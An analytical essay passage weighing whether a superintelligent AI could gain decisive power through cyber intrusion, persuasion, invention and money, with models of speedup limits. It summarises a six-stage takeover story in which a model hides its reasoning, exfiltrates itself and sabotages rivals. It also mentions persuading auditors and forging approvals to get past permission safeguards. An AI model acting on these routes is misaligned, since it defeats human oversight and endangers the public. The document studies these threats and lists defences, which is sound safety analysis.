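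Many real networks are also much easier to break into than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In the same article, an NCSC official warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At that point, in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

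Defenders benefit from the same skills. The head of the NCSC said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI used advanced models for two weeks to search a copy of its own research platform, and found a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Once a defender fixes a flaw like that, no attacker can exploit it, however intelligent. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

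In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. These flaws are mathematical, so they had been there all along, affect everyone who relies on those methods, and can't be fixed one network at a time. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. They have told the US government and are withholding their methods.

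NIST, the US standards agency, had already published replacement standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These use different mathematics, which the weaknesses don't affect. Even so, the two companies expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems over, and they call that schedule aggressive. A system that found such a weakness and kept it secret could have had months or years to exploit it before anyone thought of switching.

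It is harder to say how much power any of this would bring. Lohn notes that many people regard the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible, and that Russia relied mainly on conventional force when it invaded Ukraine. Companies can restore from backups, and governments can disconnect systems. But Lohn also thinks that a cyberattack could in principle lead to disaster in almost any other domain, and past attackers were people, who had to sleep and be paid. A system that controlled many networks at once could do damage on a scale for which past attacks offer little guidance. Governing would still be much harder than doing damage, because it requires people to keep the machinery running and follow orders.

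### Persuading people

To gain power by talking, a system needs to get someone to listen and change what that person thinks. The person then has to act on the new view, and keep acting on it when that becomes expensive or a colleague objects.

The best measurement of the middle of this process comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid research time, and earned more if they did well.

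They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

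The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared entirely when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI, without those limits, produced 294 words almost at once. So its lead seems to have come from getting more information across in the time available. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, and there is no sign that the AI found an irresistible argument that humans couldn't think of. The result also suggests that the lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at a glance, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

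The people in these conversations had all agreed to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

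| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of opportunities. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the topic.

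But lack of exposure can explain only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, the average shift among them was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is less than a sixth of the shift from the open conversation. The covert assistant could raise the subject only in passing, at most once in a session, which is much less persuasive than a quarter of an hour of argument.

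This makes persuasion an awkward tool for a system that wants to hide what it is doing. The experiment also doesn't show how long the 21-point shift lasts, because the researchers measured it straight after the conversation. In a separate test of the same people's attitudes to social media, about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

Even a large and lasting change of opinion would be only a small part of the route to power. A voter persuaded to support basic income may never act on that view, and a soldier may obey an officer whose politics he can't stand. People obey because of wages, law, habit, fear, and the expectation that everyone else will obey too. An argument can change someone's mind about a policy without changing any of these. If an argument persuades a general to do something illegal, the general still needs the colonels to cooperate.

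Suppose a system could privately ask all 10,000 employees of a large organisation to do something seriously wrong, and one in a thousand would agree. It would gain ten accomplices, but 9,990 people would have refused, and if only one in a hundred of them reported the request, the organisation would receive about a hundred reports. The system's odds would be better if it asked for things that look harmless, worked out beforehand who was likely to agree, or needed only one accomplice in the right job. The average effect of persuasion across thousands of strangers is little help in predicting what one particular person would do under pressure.

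Average shifts in opinion do matter in elections, because a few points can decide a close one. But a human would then hold the office, and the system would have to keep persuading that person. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that a system with bad objectives might persuade the people whose job is to audit it. Auditors would be especially useful to persuade because there are few of them, they have to listen to the system, and they have the authority to let it continue.

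### Inventing technology

A system could gain power by inventing things nobody else has, without needing to persuade people. It would have to come up with an idea, confirm that it works, build what it requires, and use it before others catch up or find a defence. How far intelligence alone could take it depends mostly on how it can check whether its ideas are right.

In mathematics, reasoning and calculation are enough to make discoveries. The cryptographic weaknesses are the most practical example so far, since they are mathematical facts that specialists had missed. The AI refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, cited earlier as evidence that superintelligence is possible, are another example. None of these results required laboratory experiments or clinical trials. A system far better than people at this sort of work could make a lot of progress with computing power alone.

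A great deal of engineering also happens entirely inside computers, where the system does need experiments but can run them itself, quickly and cheaply. When the Astra models tested hypotheses about Zero Energy and repaired their own tools, they were doing applied research in software. Lohn gives this as a reason to expect some of AI's largest and earliest effects in cyber conflict, because a system doing digital work can easily generate useful data through experiments or by practising against itself. Improving AI software is partly like this, which is why an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described is at least conceivable. However, training a large new model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which somebody has to own.

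For medicines, materials and weapons, the facts that decide whether a design works have often never been written down. A system that reasons better can rule out bad candidates and choose more informative experiments, so it needs fewer of them. It still needs some where existing knowledge leaves several possibilities open, and each experiment takes time and often requires somebody's permission. Producing the design then requires parts, factories and people who know how to run them.

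Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about some kinds of invention and rather weak evidence about others. Someone who argues that a system will gain dominance through invention should say which technology they mean. If it is software or code-breaking, the 2026 results already partly support their argument. If it is a new weapon, they also need to explain where the system would test it and who would build it.

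Keeping an invention to oneself is a separate difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses independently, and the joint statement cites the likelihood that others will make similar discoveries as a reason for urgency. An idea that two companies reach within months of each other would give neither a long lead. A system far ahead of every rival could keep its discoveries to itself for longer, so the value of this route depends on the size of its lead as well as the quality of its ideas.

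### Earning or taking money

Money is the most flexible of the four routes because it can buy what the others lack. With it, a system could rent computers, pay for laboratories, and hire people to work every day and follow instructions, which argument alone rarely gets people to do. The system would have to obtain the money, keep it, and find people willing to sell what it wanted.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a small part of this. In their last experiment, AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise real donations for Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. This result adds to the ones about opinion because donating is an action that costs the giver money.

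Several things made the task easier than getting rich. The researchers had arranged the conversations, the money went to a reputable charity, and each donor had to decide only once. An AI asking for money for itself would have to explain what it wanted the money for. The experiment also didn't test the work of running a business, which includes choosing what to sell, paying suppliers, dealing with a customer who won't pay, and noticing that a plan made months earlier has stopped working.

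A better test would give a system a modest sum, let it trade among real competitors for a year, and then count what remained after paying for computing power and any human help. Even a large profit would leave it far short of large-scale control, because hardly any of the people who run profitable companies could overrule a town council.

A system that started with $1 million and doubled it every year would have about $1 trillion after twenty years, roughly one per cent of what the world produces in a year. Hardly any investor has kept up such a rate for long. A system that multiplied its money by ten every year would reach $1 trillion in six years. Growth usually slows as sums get larger, because big trades move prices against the trader and a big business attracts competitors and regulators. Earning money honestly looks like a slow way to gain dominance, unless the system is also far ahead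 in technology and has something to sell that nobody else can make.

Theft could be much faster. Lohn points out that criminals already carry out many of the most disruptive cyberattacks for money, and break-ins as cheap as those on Zero Energy would lower their costs. But victims of theft tend to notice. Banks can freeze accounts, courts can seize property, and a seller who learns where the money came from may refuse it. An AI system also can't legally own anything, so it would have to work through a company or through a person who could be arrested or change their mind.

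### What is left for a defender

The routes support one another. A system could use a break-in to get money, use the money to hire people, and have them build what it has designed. If it got stuck on one route, it could switch to another, as Cortés turned to allies when his own force was too small. The same connections give defenders more chances to stop it, since a plan that depends on a bank, a contractor and a laboratory can fail at any of them.

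| Route | Shown by the end of 2026 | Not yet shown | What a defender could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Unaided break-ins to a hardened simulated network for a few hundred dollars; the discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Keeping control of a well-defended real network after its owners respond | Watch for intruders, patch quickly, disconnect and restore systems, replace weak cryptography |
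| Persuasion | Larger changes of opinion than elite debaters achieve in text; over three times the donations that canvassers raise | Getting people to do costly or forbidden things and keep doing them | Require several people to approve serious actions, limit who talks to the system, encourage reporting |
| Technology | Mathematical discoveries that specialists had missed; experiments and tool-building inside computers | Turning ideas into physical technology that nobody else can match | Control access to laboratories, materials and factories; look for the same discoveries first |
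| Money | Raising donations for a known charity in arranged conversations | Building a fortune and keeping it against competitors, banks and courts | Freeze accounts, refuse contracts, trace large purchases |

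## Allowing for what faster thinking cannot speed up

The danger of these routes depends partly on how long they take, because people who have time to notice a plan may be able to stop it. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could finish ten years of research in five weeks only if research consisted entirely of thinking.

Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a new device. It spends eight years reading, designing, arguing and analysing results, and two years waiting for experiments to finish and permits to arrive. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster gets through the eight years of thinking in about a month, but it still has to wait two years. It finishes in 2.08 years, about 4.8 times faster than the team.

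Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

- $f$ is the share of the project's time that goes on thinking.
- $s$ is how many times faster the thinking becomes.
- $S$ is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

The thinking shrinks from $f$ to $f/s$, while everything else still takes $1-f$.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
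|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps, and the overall speedup depends mostly on $f$. A hundredfold increase in thinking speed makes a project about five times faster if thinking takes up 80% of the project's time and about fifty times faster if it takes up 99%, so predicting the speedup requires a good estimate of that share.

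The value of $f$ depends on how long the project would have taken without the thinking. The usual mistake is to measure it in hours of work. If a biologist writes a paper while her cells grow, writing it faster doesn't make the cells ready any sooner.

The formula also assumes that the waiting time stays the same. A better thinker might need fewer experiments or find a way to do without the permit, so the next step is to identify what is delaying a project and whether greater intelligence could reduce the delay.

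### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or capital would add if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

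He expects high returns in biology, and guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from a few discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some also came long after they were possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

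Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which would require an average rate at least as high. These views can be consistent because slow experiments often can't finish within one year but can within ten, and many discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them side by side.

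Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress than Amodei does because it sees human imperfections and existing institutions as bigger obstacles. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the opposite objection, that nobody can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles over time. All three discuss how fast science could go if people wanted it to. A system working against people would have much less help with the same slow experiments.

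### Experiments that take the same time for everyone

A more intelligent researcher wastes fewer experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a simple model of how much this could save.

1. A researcher has a pool of hypotheses to test, and a share $r$ of them are productive, meaning that testing one leads to an advance.
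2. With probability $\beta$, the researcher picks out the best productive hypothesis. This probability is the model's measure of intelligence.
3. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and the choice is productive with probability $r$.
4. The test takes the same time whoever chose the hypothesis.

The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

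and it takes $1/\pi$ tests on average to get one. Since every test takes equally long, dividing the slower researcher's average wait by the faster one's gives the multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_1)}{\pi(\beta_2)}$$

where $\beta_1$ is the faster researcher's intelligence and $\beta_2$ is the slower one's.

Suppose a superintelligent researcher has $\beta = 0.9$ and an ordinary one has $\beta = 0.1$. If 10% of hypotheses are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligent researcher is about 4.8 times faster. If 50% are productive, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, and the superintelligent researcher is only about 1.7 times faster, because guessing works fairly well. As productive hypotheses become very rare, guessing stops helping and the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9.

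A large multiplier can still leave a long wait. If each test takes 100 days and 10% of hypotheses are productive, the ordinary researcher needs about 526 days on average to make an advance, and the superintelligent one needs about 110. No researcher in the model can make an advance in less than 100 days.

Luuk also simulated longer projects, in which some discoveries become possible only after others. Tests took one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, ten of the hypotheses that most others depended on required permission, so testing them took 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time to make every advance the researcher could reach.

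| Setting | Ordinary ($\beta = 0.1$) | Superintelligent ($\beta = 0.9$) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with permissions | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with permissions | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Slow tests leave the multiplier almost unchanged but make everything take far longer. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. (The physical problems were also somewhat harder, so test time may not explain all of this.)

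Luuk concludes that permissions slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital setting, permissions made the superintelligent researcher take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms they added less time for the superintelligent researcher (about 41 units) than for the ordinary one (about 56). The superintelligent researcher finished well before the ordinary one even when only the superintelligent one needed permissions. So in this model, permissions give people more time to react but don't put a slower human team ahead.

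The ceiling of 9 comes entirely from choosing 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, a figure nobody has measured. With 0.009 the ceiling would be 100, and Luuk's simulations with that value reached a multiplier of 55.

The formula also treats the pool of hypotheses as fixed, but in the simulations the pool changes as researchers work through it. Luuk estimates that random choices would succeed about 5% of the time in the harder settings. At that rate, the formula gives a multiplier of 6.2, well below the 8.6 and 8.9 in the table, so it estimates the exact figure poorly, even though the simulated multipliers stayed within the ceiling.

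More importantly, all the simulated researchers end up making roughly the same discoveries, and intelligence affects only how soon they make them. The simulation therefore excludes quality superintelligence, which might think of hypotheses that were not in any researcher's pool.

Real researchers can also design better experiments. Each test in the simulation settles one hypothesis with a yes or no, but biologists already run screens that test thousands of genes in a single batch of cells. Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that needs slow testing. That is true, but researchers do that testing only once, and the method can then save time on every later experiment. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out.

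The researchers in the model also run only one test at a time. If a tenth of hypotheses are productive, someone with a hundred laboratories could test a hundred at once and expect about ten advances in the first round, even choosing at random. Luuk answers that discoveries build on one another, so some rounds have to wait for earlier ones. How much parallel work helps therefore depends on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. A system without money or allies would also first have to get access to other people's laboratories.

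Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. It works best where the theory is good or there are plenty of past results to learn from, as in predicting protein structures. Without either, a simulation mostly reflects its maker's guesses, and somebody has to check it against real observations.

### Missing facts and unpredictable systems

Luuk argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led Einstein to it. Amodei makes a similar point about present-day particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by helping them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

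Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, so keeping information from it would be an unreliable safeguard. Luuk replies that even correct reasoning needs confirmation, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This example is weaker than it looks, because a system can act on a theory without the certainty that physicists require before they announce a discovery. If it is 90% confident and would lose little by failing, it can act without waiting for confirmation.

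How much time better reasoning can save depends partly on whether the missing fact can be worked out from what people already know. Much of the evidence behind CRISPR was available for decades before anyone saw what to do with it, so a better reasoner could have saved years. If two theories agree with every existing measurement, better reasoning might show which measurement to make next, but it can't supply the result.

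Chaos also puts some facts about the future out of reach. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost perfect soon becomes useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this gives some skills a low ceiling, even for unlimited intelligence. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

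Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius $R$ = 2 cm and at least $L$ = 5 cm from the next. Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths that are a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, the bounce doubles the difference, and the paths spread further apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least $2L/R$, or 5. After twelve bounces, a gap the width of an atom has become

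$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10}\ \text{m} \approx 2.4\ \text{cm}$$

which is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than this, so nobody can predict more than about twelve bounces.

Better measurement helps very little here. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

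Heninger points out that people still get good at pinball by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper and send it up ramps that return it safely. Similarly, a planner can often choose methods with predictable results. The overall statistics of many chaotic systems are also predictable. For example, a casino can predict roughly what it will earn this month without knowing where the roulette ball will land on each spin.

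AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to stories in which a boxed AI takes control by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events. Chaos makes such plans impossible. It might also limit manipulation. Neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, so a system could not find the ideal thing to say by trying every sentence on a simulated listener. But much of what people do is predictable without simulating their neurons, and nobody knows how much of human behaviour depends on chaotic activity in the brain.

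*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also rule out complicated human plans, yet humans carry them out in the same chaotic world. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that humans have already found most of the regularities worth finding. The post adds that control can replace prediction. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough makes it stand upright. Chaos therefore rules out particular plans, but this doesn't establish how many others would still work.

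### How near people are to the limit

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less as plans get longer. Their main evidence, which AI Impacts discusses, is that doctors, lawyers and economists in Sweden have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This difference could have other causes. If voters and company boards also select for charisma, the leaders they choose will be less clever on average, even if intelligence is just as useful to a leader. AI Impacts thinks a superintelligence's advantage over people with AI advisers may be smaller than one would expect, but not close to zero.

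In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

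Forecasting has since provided a partial test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with people with unusually good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecast by May 2026 but was still far behind the professionals.

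Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to reach roughly the human level and stay there. Their prediction would be refuted if AI kept improving and did much better than the best human teams on the same questions. Until then, even if AI catches up, the results fit both their view and the view that AI is passing through the human level on its way up.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI's success in raising more money than professional canvassers doesn't settle this either, since people often give to charity willingly.

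### Permission and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Henrich, they attribute humanity's growing power to better knowledge and tools, not to better brains. On this view, people can keep gaining power by using AI tools, and the way to stay in control is to prevent capable systems from acquiring much power of their own.

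They expect AI to gain influence slowly because organisations change slowly. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Safety adds further delay. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

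This is good evidence about how quickly people will hand important work to AI, but much weaker evidence about a system that takes power without waiting to be given it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". When Amodei says an AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done faster, he is likewise describing an aligned AI.

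Permission differs from the other limits because a dishonest system might get around it by forging an approval or finding a supplier who doesn't ask for one. Dishonesty wouldn't make cells grow faster. Luuk's simulations leave out this possibility, as well as the possibility that someone refuses permission altogether. A bank's refusal can end a plan that a slow approval would only have delayed. Whether a system could get around a refusal depends on the safeguard. It would have to find a weakness, gain the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded.

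AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improving AI systems would soon make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Such systems might well overturn estimates of how many experiments a project needs or how hard a safeguard is to evade, but they would do less to shorten the experiments that are still necessary.

### Discounting a whole plan

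The ten-year project shows how much these details matter. Suppose its two years of waiting consist of six three-month rounds of experiments and a six-month wait for a permit. In the table below, the thinking is always a hundred times faster than the team's, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the plan | Time needed | Times faster than the team |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking only | 25 months | 4.8 |
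| Better choices reduce six rounds of experiments to two | 13 months | 9.3 |
| Both rounds run at the same time | 10 months | 12 |
| The system goes ahead without the permit | 4 months | 30 |
| All the experiments run on a computer within a day | 1 month | about 120 |

The numbers are invented, but a real plan raises the same questions about how many experiments it needs, which must wait for others, how long each takes, and who can block it. Plans in software or mathematics can come close to the last row, while plans for a new drug or weapon will usually be nearer the top.

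Each shortcut also has requirements. Running both rounds at once takes twice as much laboratory space, and a simulation can replace the laboratory only if it is accurate. Going ahead without the permit saves six months, but the system then has to hide the work from inspectors and rely on everyone who supplies or builds the device to keep quiet.

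## Judging whether an advantage would be decisive

A system could carry out a plan faster than any human team and still face governments, companies and other AI systems able to stop it. The second premise therefore requires a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one sufficient for complete world domination. A system that could at most crash the banks, or kill a million people before its operators shut it down, could cause a catastrophe but would not meet this definition.

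Bostrom's definition covers only what the holder could do, and he treats its willingness separately. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. That works for studying governments, because a weapon that no leader would ever use changes little. In this argument, requiring willingness would bring assumptions about the system's goals into a premise about its power, so Bostrom's definition is better here.

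For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and people still argue about whether that advantage was decisive. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argues that the US could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered its balance. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by sending its army across the rest of Europe. Several senior American officers did want a preventive war. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." So even a monopoly on the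 most powerful weapon yet built, held by the world's richest country, was at best a borderline case of a decisive advantage.

The requirements also depend on who holds the advantage. A state that commands a superintelligence already has an army and a tax base, and it can get its way by announcing a new weapon and threatening to use it. A company has money and data centres, but a government could seize them. A single system acting on its own would usually have to keep its means secret, since people who learned of them would try to take them away. An actor that has to keep its means secret can't rely on threats and has to use them, which tends to do more harm. Many cooperating systems might have more resources between them, but each would have to trust the others not to betray it.

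The argument about goals mainly concerns systems acting on their own. But a state's advantage can become its system's advantage if the system controls the weapons and then stops obeying the state.

### A takeover in six stages

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares describe a single system gaining a decisive advantage. They offer the story as one illustration, and are much more confident about its ending than about the steps leading to it.

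In the story, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, does most of its reasoning in a form people can't read, and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems, and Sable spends some of that time on plans of its own.

| Stage | What happens | What has to go right for Sable |
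|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Sable forms a plan to get out of its makers' control | Nobody deciphers its reasoning, and further training leaves its aims intact |
| Escaping | It copies itself out and runs on computers Galvanic doesn't control | It finds a weakness in the security, nobody notices a very large file leaving, and it can get enough chips elsewhere |
| Gathering means | It gets money and recruits people, some of whom don't know whom they are working for | Banks, police and its own helpers don't expose it, and its copies keep working together |
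| Holding off rivals | It tries to prevent anyone from building an AI that could compete with it | It can reach every serious competitor, and its sabotage looks like ordinary failure |
| Weakening humanity | It causes the release of an engineered virus that later gives many people cancer | The virus works as designed, nobody traces it, and enough people survive to keep the electricity on |
| Replacing people | A desperate world gives AI more chips and robots, until Sable no longer needs humans | People trust AI at that moment, and machines can run mines, factories and power stations |

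Some of this has become easier to believe since the book came out. For example, models have broken into a hardened network without human help. The virus is much harder to assess. Sable would have to get the design right despite facing the same delays in biological experiments as everyone else. The virus would also have to do an intermediate amount of damage, because a mild epidemic would leave Sable's opponents strong and a very severe one would stop the power stations and chip factories Sable still depends on.

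A setback at one stage need not end the plan. Sable can open another account if a bank freezes one, and it can try another laboratory if the first refuses an order. Discovery is more serious because it could turn everybody against Sable at once and make all the later stages harder.

Copying and speed separate Sable from a very clever criminal. Suppose a system runs 100,000 copies of itself, each working ten times as fast as a person, day and night. Over the 168 hours in a week, they do as much work as 4.2 million people working forty hours each. The system doesn't have to recruit these workers, and none of them will tell an outsider about the work. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the work divides neatly and that the system can get the chips, which might be difficult for an escaped system.

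The story also depends on Sable being well ahead of every other AI. If several companies had models just as good, and some of those models were searching for intruders, Sable would find it much harder to hide and escape.

### Whether a lead grows by itself

The usual reason to expect one system to get far ahead is Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out the conditions under which this process could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers.

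He treats AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI progress helps in two ways: AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, and each chip gets through more work on the tasks AI can already do. Two limits apply to the amount of research $R$:

$$R \le L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

- $L$ is the number of human researchers.
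- $X$ is the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of researchers it is equivalent to.
- $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do.
- $\sigma$ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

A company with 1,000 researchers and chips that supply the equivalent of another 4,000 can never do more than five times its original research, even if AI can do nearly every task. If the company instead has unlimited chips but AI can do only half the tasks, the second limit applies. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, the company can do at most 5.9 times its original research. With $\sigma$ at 0, it can only double its research, the same result Amdahl's law gives when half of a project becomes instantaneous.

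Human labour therefore caps the gain as long as only people can do some of the necessary tasks. The cap rises steeply as the number of those tasks falls. When AI can do 90% of the necessary tasks, the cap is 10 times the original amount of research if $\sigma$ is 0 and about 370 times if $\sigma$ is 0.61.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles both efficiency and the human-labour cap. Tadepalli estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 of the cap. The first figure comes from efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so a small error in either growth rate could push it below one. When he drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

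The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could slow progress, and AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, which could speed it up. Because humans always do some of the tasks in the model, it can't describe what happens once AI does all of them.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on how long each round of improvement takes. He discusses an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed reaches infinity after four years.

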